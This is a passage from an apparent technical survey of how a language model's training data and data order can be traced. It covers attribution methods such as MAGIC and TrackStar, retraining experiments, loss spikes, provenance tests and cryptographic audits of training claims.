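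By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. For one passage, the test could have detected a difference as small as 0.025, so the effect had probably shrunk. For the other, it could have detected only a difference of at least 0.079, which is larger than the original effect, so the result is little evidence that the effect had shrunk. The change also moved the final parameters by 44.1% of the distance between models trained with different seeds, without detectably changing loss on unseen text. A large movement in the parameters is therefore weak evidence of a large change in behaviour.

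### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, accounts for both the optimizer and the later training steps. Each training example has a weight, which is 1 in the real run and would be 0 if the developer had removed the example. MAGIC calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the final model's output. This derivative through all of training is called a metagradient.

The calculation starts from the finished model and works backwards. At each step, the software loads the saved training state and the batch. It calculates how much each example's weight affected the output through that update, then how the output depended on the state before the update, and moves to the previous step. In the toy model with A first, the result is −1 for A's weight and +4 for B's. MAGIC predicts that the parameter would end at 7 without A and at 2 without B, and both predictions are exactly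 right. Without either batch, it predicts 6 + 1 − 4 = 3, but the parameter would stay at 4. The error arises because the method adds up separate effects, while B moves the parameter less when A hasn't first moved it in the opposite direction.

*GUILD* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, explains that the underlying algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few checkpoints and reruns the updates between them to rebuild any state in between. This requires checkpoints that contain the full training state, the exact data order, and a replay that doesn't diverge from the original run because of rounding errors. Pythia's published checkpoints lack the optimizer values, so a researcher would have to rerun training from the start.

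For a training run of T steps, REPLAY needs about as much computation as T + T log T training steps, and its memory use grows with log T. In practice, each metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any set of training examples. But those predictions apply to only one test example, so explaining 100 answers would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs.

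To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the losses MAGIC predicted with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, as we would expect from the toy model.

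These are the best results of any method here, but both language-model experiments concerned fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pre-training. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight doesn't sharply change the metagradient. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to train for a few hundred steps first and estimate the influence only of examples seen after that, but this gives no information about the earliest text.

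### How far back the calculation can reach

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but the test problems required adding and then multiplying.

On the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed because the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step back through training, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. When Lee and colleagues capped the metagradient's size, every score was finite, but the correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance.

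Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. From each of four checkpoints of the larger model, the team trained for another 100 steps on new text and attributed only those steps. The typical correlation with retraining was at least 0.86 in all four cases and at least 0.99 in three. TracIn in its simplest form, a dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint, scored near zero on the same tests. In the smaller model, MAGIC's correlation fell to −0.08 when the stretch grew to 400 steps, but the batches were also smaller, so length may not be the only cause.

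The study also provides the clearest evidence that run-specific and average attribution differ for real models. Lee and colleagues rescored the same sequences after changing the seed, the batch size or the optimizer. The new rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 with the old ones, so the sequences that mattered in one run were almost no help in predicting which would matter in another.

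Patterns for whole types of text did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of sequences as in the corpus, but they were also that common among the most harmful 5%. The scores therefore show that the model was sensitive to these types of text, but not whether it benefited from them overall. The team settled that question by retraining the model without each type. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the team removed random text instead. Part of this difference may be due to layout, because the worked examples had the same format as the test.

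### Progress towards the final parameters

All these methods need a test example. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* instead scores training text by how far it moved the parameters towards their final values. If Δₜ is the movement at step t, the score of the batch is the reduction in squared distance:

C(Bₜ) = ‖θ_T − θₜ‖² − ‖θ_T − θₜ₊₁‖² = 2Δₜ · (θ_T − θₜ) − ‖Δₜ‖²

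For plain gradient descent, Δₜ is −ηg, where g is the batch's gradient, so the score becomes 2ηg · (θₜ − θ_T) − η²‖g‖². An example that contributed the movement Δₖ gets

C(zₖ) = 2Δₖ · (θ_T − θₜ) − Δₖ · Δₜ

The last term contains the whole batch's movement, so an example's score depends on the other examples in its batch. Suppose the parameters are at (0, 0) and will finish at (3, 4), and two examples move them by (1, 1) and (0, −1). Together the examples move the parameters to (1, 0), and the squared distance to the final point falls from 25 to 20. The first example scores 14 − 1 = 13 and the second scores −8 − 0 = −8, so the scores add up to the reduction of 5.

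The study used the data order to sample sequences that the Pythia model had read between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, then treated them all as if the model had read them at the earlier checkpoint. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked around step 40,000. Before about step 70,000, around 1% of sequences or fewer pushed the parameters away from their final values, but by the end of training 8% to 10% did. Literature tended to score better early in training, while science and computing tended to score better later. Other model sizes showed a similar pattern.

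The study mainly validated its scores by comparing them with exact scores from the 70-million-parameter model, which tests the approximation but not what the score means. It did not retrain models without the high-scoring text. Its formula for single examples assumes plain gradient descent, although Pythia was trained with Adam. When the study scored text by its effect on the loss in particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. Speck and Shepard's displaced models also show that distance between parameters can be a poor guide to behaviour.

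### Splitting up each update exactly

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* uses ExPLAIND, a method that averages the test gradient along the line between the parameters before and after an update. TracIn instead approximates the change in loss as linear. With ExPLAIND's averaging, the change in loss divides exactly into a part for each sequence in the batch, a part for the gradients AdamW carried over from earlier steps, and a part for weight decay.

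The study of Pythia could not use this exact version because the optimizer values were missing, so the researchers left out the carried-over part and estimated the usual gradient sizes from other data. They simulated one update at each checkpoint, using a batch from the end of Pythia's training data with the sequences of interest added. They used the data-order record only to find text that nearly all the checkpoints had not yet been trained on, not to look up when the model had trained on each sequence. The results therefore describe what training on a sequence would have done at each checkpoint, not what it did in the actual run.

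The researchers checked their results in two ways. First, they used a checkpoint to predict which of 128 sequences the final model would have memorised. At step 10,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss alone gave 84.4% accuracy, and adding measurements from the decomposition raised this to 90.6%, a difference of eight sequences. Second, they set to zero the very small share of parameters that the method linked most strongly to memorisation. The model stopped reproducing the memorised sequences, while its loss on other text changed little. This is good evidence that the method finds where the model stores the sequences, but it doesn't confirm which training text caused the model to memorise them or to forget others.

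### Searching a whole pre-training corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used only the final checkpoint, instead of following the training run, so that they could search all the training data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, computes each passage's gradient, corrects for the usual size of each entry, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. The index takes 87 TB. To explain an answer, TrackStar finds the passages whose compressed gradients point most nearly in the same direction as the answer's.

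Retraining at this size would have taken too much compute, so Chang and colleagues trained the final model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The probability rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar's top ten passages, compared with 0.83 for passages from an ordinary word search. But the word search's top ten included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the questions, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar's. Many of TrackStar's other results mentioned only one of the names involved, which may still make a particular answer more likely.

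The extra training step shows how a passage would affect the finished model, which may differ from how it affected the model when first trained on. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns some common facts early, so by the end of training the gradients for those facts are small and the passages it learned them from are hard to find. TrackStar does not use the data order, so it cannot correct for this.

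A researcher could use the data order to combine this kind of search with MAGIC. TrackStar would produce a list of candidate passages, and the record would show when the model was trained on each one. The researcher could then replay the hundred or so steps around each point and calculate the passage's effect over that stretch, but would still have to retrain the model to find out whether the effect lasted.

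## Testing a suspected cause by changing the data and retraining

A batch can come just before a change in behaviour without causing it. The change may have been building up over thousands of earlier steps, or the model may have reached a state in which many different batches would have triggered it. Sometimes the change doesn't last. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a 3.7-billion-parameter model whose score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint, with no jump in the training loss, and recovered by the next. A search of the batches before the drop would probably have found some odd text, because almost any long stretch of web data contains some.

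Attribution scores can also suggest which training text may have caused a change in a model's behaviour. To test this, a researcher has to return to a point in training before the change, alter the text, train again from there and see whether the change still happens.

### The branch-and-compare experiment

1. Decide in advance what to measure and at which step.
2. Restore a full training state from before the model trained on the suspected text, along with everything else an accurate replay needs.
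3. Train an unaltered branch on the original data. If the change doesn't reappear, its absence from an altered branch will mean nothing.
4. Train several branches with the suspected text altered and everything else the same. Marin changed its data and its shuffle together when it restarted, so it couldn't separate their effects.
5. Train several placebo branches, each with the same amount of unrelated text altered instead.
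6. Compare all the branches at the same step.

The placebo branches show how much the result varies when the suspected text stays in place.

A convincing result needs at least four branches of each kind, unless we make assumptions about how the scores vary. Suppose all four branches without the suspected text score lower than all four placebo branches. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two groups of four, and only 2 of them put the four lowest scores in one group. If the text made no difference, chance would produce one of these 2 splits 2.9% of the time. With three branches of each kind the figure is 10%, and with one of each it is 100%, because one score is always lower than the other.

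Smaller effects need more branches. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16(σ/δ)²

branches of each kind, where δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation between placebo branches. An effect as large as one standard deviation needs about 16 of each, and one half that size needs about 64. The formula is a little too optimistic for large effects. For an effect of two standard deviations it gives 4, but 6 would be safer.

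### Pythia's pronoun experiment

Biderman and colleagues used retraining to test whether the pronouns in the data affect a model's gender bias. They used the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters that had trained on the deduplicated Pile. They restored each model's parameters and optimizer values from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated that last 7% with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

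They measured bias with WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. In their version of WinoBias, the model is given a sentence about two people with different occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. A score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences.

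The altered models gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias at every size, and the largest model's answers went from favouring stereotypes to going against them. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. The change did little harm to general ability, with no major drop in accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The paper shows these effects only in charts and does not state their sizes.

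Biderman and colleagues report only one altered branch for each setting and no placebo branches, so the ordinary variation between branches is unknown. The agreement between the four model sizes is only weak evidence that the pronouns had an effect, because all four would move in the expected direction 1 time in 16 even if the pronouns made no difference.

The WinoBias result may also mean only that the models learned that masculine pronouns had become rare. If half the questions concern stereotypically female occupations, a model that always answers "her" scores exactly 0.5 and looks unbiased. That can't explain a score below 0.5, so the largest model must have changed in some other way too, unless its result was chance.

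The experiment also does not show that the original pronouns in the last 7% caused the original bias, because the new text actively taught the models something different. A branch with neutral pronouns, or with the sentences containing pronouns removed, would come closer to testing this. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues write that research on gender bias has yet to build on this work.

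### PaLM's loss spikes

Developers of large models have often run a rougher version of this experiment to deal with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. In the best-known case, PaLM, the developers saw dozens of spikes, according to Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, while *COPUS* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20 for the 540-billion-parameter version. The developers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, including those from just before and during it. The spikes did not return, and the skipped batches caused none when the developers later trained the model on them.

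| | Batches from around the spike | Other batches |
|---|---|---|
| State just before the spike | Spike | No spike |
| A different state | No spike | Ordinary training |

The spike therefore depended on the combination of the text and the model's state. But this doesn't show that the skipped text was unusual. PaLM's developers could repeat training exactly, so an unaltered restart would have spiked again, and skipping a few hundred unrelated batches might have prevented the spike just as well. A placebo branch that skipped unrelated batches instead would have tested this.

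Molybog and colleagues saw similar spikes in a 546-billion-parameter model at Meta. In most cases the loss recovered within about a dozen steps without any skipping, so when the loss recovers after skipping, the skipping may not be the cause. They attribute the spikes to the Adam optimizer, which they argue can enter a state where its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss.

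The loss of the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed ten times from step 199,500. Six attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. When the team went back to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike. The report calls these attempts replays, and if they all used the same batches, whether that text caused a spike depended on the state from which training resumed. The sixth attempt, which did not spike in those few steps, suggests that even tiny differences between restarts can decide the outcome.

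Restarting from an earlier step didn't end the instability. New spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a restart from step 200,000 got past the spikes.

Results from two smaller models in the family support the same conclusion. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches at every step, but the 7-billion model needed 3.9 rollbacks to earlier checkpoints per 100,000 steps and the 32-billion model needed no more than 1.2, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

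### Repeated text around spikes

With a record of the data order, developers can at least see what was in the batches when the loss jumped. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool that extracts the batches for any chosen step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches from around loss spikes contained many sequences in which a short string of tokens repeated over and over.

The link was inconsistent. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or under one data order but not after a reshuffle. The team also found that sequences associated with spikes had appeared in other batches without causing any.

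The team then compared two runs, one of which ignored the loss on sequences with 32 or more such repetitions. That run had far fewer spikes in the size of its gradients, though it still had some. The comparison is better evidence than the inspection alone, because it tests what happens without the repeated text. It supports the claim that repeated text causes spikes, but doesn't show that a particular sequence caused a particular spike.

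*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also traces two spikes at the very start of training to data that included sequences of a single token repeated throughout. In the same run, the loss dipped 16 times at regular intervals during each phase of training. The team had divided each phase's data into 16 equal parts, and duplicated documents sat at about the same place in every part. Text that a model has just seen is easy to predict, so the loss fell on the batches that contained duplicates. The dips had no measurable effect on training.

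The text with the highest loss during a spike may not be the cause either. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained small models at high learning rates to produce spikes. At the peak of one spike, the worst prediction was the end of the word "Commandery", with a loss of 610. Replacing the preceding token, "Command", with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The passage came from validation text, which the model never trained on, so it can't have caused the spike.

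Chen and colleagues went back and skipped the batches that had triggered a spike, but this only delayed the next one. In five matched pairs of runs, changing the model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers in a stable range, greatly reduced the spikes with the data unchanged. In these models, the batch seems to have affected when a spike happened more than whether one happened.

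### Inserting known text at chosen steps

Researchers can also add text to a training run and track what the model learns from it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B. It used 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real text, matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert and which to hold out. The inserted documents replaced 0.2% of the original sequences. AI2's released run, which had the same data order, served as the comparison run without the insertions.

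Inserting one copy of a document the model had not seen before raised that document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, making each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of the pairs. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32.

The researchers compared the two runs at 24 checkpoints. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early insertions had a larger effect at first but also had longer to fade:

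| When the model saw the document | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | About 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | About 0.018 |

Anyone who tested only the final model would have concluded that timing made no difference and that the model forgot nothing. The gaps between checkpoints probably hid some of the early forgetting, as in the Pythia study.

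The held-out documents were essential for separating the effect of training on a particular paper from a more general improvement. The altered model also improved by 0.0421 per token on arXiv papers that neither run had trained on, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. Some of the general improvement could come from differences in hardware and software between the two runs. The researchers think the data are the more likely cause, because arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text and showed the largest general improvement.

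Inserting thousands of documents into one branch takes much less compute than training thousands of branches, but the documents can affect one another. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also placed many experiments in a single run of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Even after 70% of training, the loss rose and fell from batch to batch in the same pattern as in the original run. This suggests that the experiments did not destabilise training, but the loss on ordinary batches is too coarse a measure to rule out interactions between them.

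### Removing, replacing or delaying the text

The way a researcher alters the data determines what the experiment can show:

| Change | Question it answers | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the text | Would the change have happened without it? | Later text may move to earlier steps |
| Replace it | Does it have a different effect from the replacement? | The replacement has effects of its own |
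| Delay it | Does its effect depend on when the model sees it? | The model still sees the text, and something else must fill the gap |

If text is removed and the software closes the gap, the model trains on every later batch earlier than in the original run, with different parameters and perhaps a different learning rate. Keeping the text but ignoring its loss, as the OLMo 2 team did, leaves all the other sequences in their original batches. In a Pythia batch of 1,024 sequences, ignoring one would increase the weight of each of the others by only about 0.1%.

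Replacement also keeps the rest of the training data in the same order. Random text from the same source is usually the best substitute for testing whether specific content mattered. Substituting deliberately opposite text, such as the feminine pronouns in Pythia, has a larger effect but is a test of something else.

Delaying the text can separate its influence from that of the model's state. If the change moves to the later step along with the text, the text is probably responsible. If it still happens at the original step, something else caused it. If it disappears, as PaLM's spikes did, it probably required both the text and the earlier state. The training system for the Ling models, described in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), delays text automatically. When the loss spikes, the system skips the update and randomly mixes the same data into later batches. This worked well for keeping training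 stable, but as an experiment it lacks a branch in which the update went ahead, for comparison.

### Why a late branch says little about early text

Pythia's 7% branches started after the models had completed 93% of their training. Each altered model shared all of that training with the original, so comparing them can't show what the earlier text contributed. For example, a bias from the first few thousand steps would be present in both.

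The effect of text seen late in training isn't a reliable guide to the effect of the same text seen earlier. The learning rate is usually lower late in training, so a late test can miss an effect that would have been large at the start. The effect also has less time to fade, so the test can find one that would have vanished over a full run. Early text may also change how the model learns from everything that follows, and a run that starts from a late checkpoint can't show this.

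To test whether text seen early in training had a lasting effect, a researcher has to branch the run before that text and train each branch to the end. A full run of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 GPU-hours. Four altered and four placebo branches would take about 18,800 GPU-hours over the last 7% of training, but about 268,000 from near the start. Training the early branches for only a few thousand steps uses less compute and can show whether the text had an immediate effect, but not whether that effect would have lasted.

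## Testing claims about where a model came from

A data-order record can also serve as evidence about a model's history. A developer who suspects that a rival further trained a copy of its model can look for traces of its data order in the rival's model. An auditor who doubts a developer's account of its training data can check whether the checkpoints fit the declared text and order. Unlike a developer checking its own software for mistakes, the auditor can't assume that the record hasn't been falsified.

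### Looking for one model's data order in another

Models tend to predict text slightly better if they saw it recently in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. The original developer takes a random sample of its training sequences and measures the log-likelihood the suspect model gives to each. If the suspect model descends from the original, sequences from later in the original training run should tend to score higher.

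Some text is much easier to predict than other text, which can hide this pattern. The developer can reduce the problem by subtracting the scores of a reference model that is known to be unrelated to the original run. The scores below are invented:

| Position in the original run | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −150 | −151 | +1 | 1 |
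| 2 | −90 | −94 | +4 | 3 |
| 3 | −210 | −212 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | −120 | −125 | +5 | 4 |
| 5 | −170 | −177 | +7 | 5 |

The test uses Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of sequences and d is the difference between a sequence's position and its rank. Two sequences are each off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Without the reference model, ρ would be −0.3.

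If the suspect model is unrelated to the original run, its scores would have been the same no matter how the original developer had shuffled the data. All 120 orders of these five sequences were equally likely, and only 5 of them give a correlation of 0.9 or more. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong by chance, is therefore 5/120, or 4.2%.

This reasoning holds even if both models trained on the same corpus. Tests that compare the models' outputs can give misleading results in that case. In one such test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B scored as more similar to the separately trained "deduplicated" version (0.798) than to a fine-tuned copy of itself (0.771).

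The guarantee depends on the training data being shuffled randomly. If a developer trained on news first and computer code last, any model good at code might show a correlation. When training has several stages, the developer should therefore compare sequences within a single stage.

### Results on real models

The correlations in real models are small, about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. Chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.02 or more in about 26% of tests with 1,000 sequences, but in only about one in 8 billion tests with 100,000 sequences.

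Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo, mostly by fine-tuning. According to their appendix, they used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and 1 million to 5 million for OLMo. The main text gives the Pythia figure as 100,000 tokens, but that is too little text for correlations this small to produce the reported p-values.

In their tables, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 34 of the 41 models. Of the other seven, three were OLMo models with p-values below 10⁻⁴, and four were Pythia models, all among the smallest models tested. Three of these Pythia models had p-values above 10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning had also made these three much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising their loss from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The p-values for six unrelated models were all above 0.1.

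Traces of the data order can survive much further training. Pythia 6.9B's data order up to step 70,000 was still detectable at step 140,000, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. OLMo 7B's first-pass order was detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens, though the test needed 64 million tokens of text. The test also matched the Pythia 2.8B model labelled "deduplicated", a label that is in doubt, to the order of the standard Pile rather than the deduplicated Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

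Testing a model through a commercial service would have cost about $179 at one provider's prices in May 2025, assuming the test used 64 million tokens and the service returned probabilities. If a service returns only text, the developer can submit the start of each training sequence and check whether the model produces the correct next token. For OLMo 7B, trying this once on each of 3 million sequences gave a p-value of 0.00016.

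### When only the text is available

Sometimes the developer can't prompt the suspect model and has only text it produced, such as social media posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this case.

The method that needs less compute counts how many short runs of tokens the text shares with each training batch, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. It needs a lot of text. For a Pythia checkpoint with no further training, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After another 10,000 training steps, the median p-value with 19.2 million tokens rose to 0.044.

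The other method repeats the last part of the original run several times, with the same data in a new order each time. If the text came from the original model, that model should give it a higher probability than the models trained on the reordered data do. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this on AI2's three differently ordered versions of OLMo 2 7B. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave 0.06 or more. These p-values are approximate, and there were only two models for comparison. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working once the suspect model had trained on extra text equal to 1% of the original run.

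### What a match shows

A very small p-value shows that the suspect model's scores are connected with the original data order. Descent is usually the obvious explanation, but a model trained separately on the same order could also match. All Pythia models trained on the same version of the Pile share one order, so the 1.4-billion-parameter model should match the 6.9-billion-parameter model's record even though neither descends from the other. Anyone who trained a new model on a published data order could also produce a match.

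A dishonest developer could even invent the order by scoring some text with a rival's model, sorting the text by those scores, and presenting the result as its own training record. The invented order would then correlate perfectly with the rival model's scores. A developer can guard against this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of its record before the rival releases its model. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value.

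A large p-value does not prove that the models are unrelated. The test also has little practical use for detecting distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reports that pilot experiments found a signal only with enormous amounts of such output, possibly as much as the original training data. Potts, one of the test's developers, leaves open whether someone could hide that one model was derived from another with little effort.

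### Checking which data a developer used

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a procedure called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives an auditor the training text in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training, so the auditor starts with checks that need less compute.

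The procedure first limits the developer's freedom to choose the order of the training data. The developer hashes every training example, then gets a seed by hashing the results together with a number it chooses. This seed determines the initial parameters and the data order. Changing one character in one document would change the seed and therefore the whole order, which makes it very hard to design false data that leads to the finished model. The auditor recomputes the seed and checks that the first checkpoint matches it. This check also makes it hard for the developer to hide that it started from another model.

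Next, the auditor measures how well each checkpoint remembers the text declared for the interval just before it:

M = average loss on unseen text − loss on the declared text

Suppose the loss is 3.20 on both unseen text and the declared text at one checkpoint. At the next, it is 3.15 on unseen text and 3.10 on the declared text. The gap between them, M, has risen from 0 to 0.05, which suggests that the model trained on the declared text between the two checkpoints.

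To test the order, the auditor compares each example's gain in M with the median gain across all the training data. If the declared order is false, about half the examples from any interval should be above the median. A false order would put 65 or more out of 100 examples above it only about 0.2% of the time.

The auditor can also estimate the most declared text the developer could have skipped. Suppose 10% of unseen examples have gains below some cutoff, and 5% of declared examples do. Skipped examples should fall below the cutoff about as often as unseen ones, so even if every declared example below it was skipped, the developer skipped only about half of the declared text.

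These checks use 1% of the text and add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The auditor also looks for sudden changes in the loss or the parameters, then retrains suspicious intervals and a few random ones, which takes extra compute.

### Which false records the checks catch

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, with these results:

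| False record | Result |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints joined from two different runs | Caught, because the parameters jump and the later checkpoints don't remember the earlier text |
| Made-up checkpoints between two real ones | Caught, because they show no memory of the text just declared |
| 5% of the declared text skipped | Flagged for retraining |
| 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from GitHub, added to one interval | Missed by the memory test, but flagged because the parameters moved unusually far |
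| A small amount of undeclared text | Missed |

The memory test misses added text because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, so the method can't rule out training on a particular copyrighted book or a few harmful examples. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute a seed from text that doesn't exist yet. Among the published Pythia models, the memory effect was clearer in the larger ones but weaker near the end of training.

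### Later methods and their costs

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check the training run while it is happening. At each step, their software saves fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer values and the data. Each entry depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain. The software also recomputes about 1% of steps, chosen at random. Recomputation alone would catch a single altered step about 1% of the time, but if 500 steps were altered, it would catch at least one about 99.3% of the time.

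For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. It reliably detected added text, which the 2023 memory test could not do. It also lets others check whether a particular text was in the training data without seeing the rest. But the recording program runs on the developer's own computers, and the practical version assumes the developer can't tamper with it.

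A customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model has a similar problem. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) rerun random parts of the training, possibly on different hardware, and accept differences in the gradients that are no larger than those between honest runs. For a run of a million steps that updated only 24.9 million parameters, they estimated that checking 5% of the run would add 14.3% to the compute. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps would take about 50 GB, compared with about 100 TB for saving it at every step.

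Su and colleagues also tested a memory check modelled on proof-of-training-data against deliberate changes to particular answers. The changes succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check. The test left out the retraining that is part of the full procedure.

Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a claim about a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. Proving a whole training run is still impractical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving Pythia's 143,000 steps would take about four years, and each step of a large language model would take longer to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a more natural place to start when it changes only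 a small added component.

Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model scores on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has fixed the parameters. Proving the operations they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof does not show what data the developer used for training, but an auditor could use this method to test a suspected training passage. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorised the passage.

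### Who can see the record

A developer may not want to publish saved batches if they contain private or licensed text. It could publish an index map instead, but outsiders can't use the map without the corpus. A document index that gives file locations can reveal the developer's sources even if it contains no text.

| What the developer releases | What others can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus and its order | Run the descent test and look up any batch | Exposes all the text |
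| Part of the corpus and its order | Run the descent test on that part | Gives no information about the rest |
| A hash of each sequence | Check whether text they already have is in the record | Finds exact matches only |
| One hash of the whole record | Detect later changes to the record | They can't check any text until the developer reveals it |
| Full access for an auditor | Rely on the auditor's findings | The developer must trust the auditor with its data |
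| A zero-knowledge proof | Check the proven claim without seeing the data | Takes too much compute for a full training run |

Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing part of the training order, such as the relative positions of Wikipedia articles. The descent test remains valid because articles taken from a shuffled corpus are still in random order. A developer that releases nothing can run the test itself, but others have to trust the result it reports.

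Hashes of individual sequences can reveal more than the developer intends. Someone can guess a sequence, hash the guess and look for a match, which is a risk for form letters where only a name or number has to be guessed. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each sequence before hashing it, but then nobody else can check a sequence until the developer reveals its value.

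Choi and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for disclosing only part of the data. The developer hashes each sequence, combines and hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left to publish. To show later that a sequence was in the record, the developer reveals the sequence and one neighbouring hash from each level. For Pythia's 146,432,000 sequences, that means 28 hashes, or 896 bytes. Revealing these proves that the sequence was in the record when the developer published the hash, but not that the model trained on it.

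In a system called ZkAudit, the developer commits to its dataset and parameters and proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Auditors can then request calculations on the committed data. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

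Proof-of-training-data requires the developer to trust the auditor with its text, parameters and code. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes giving the auditor only hashes of these files. A computing cluster that both sides trust would receive the files themselves, run the checks and report whether the developer passed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce rules on AI computing, rates proof of training as still needing research and development.
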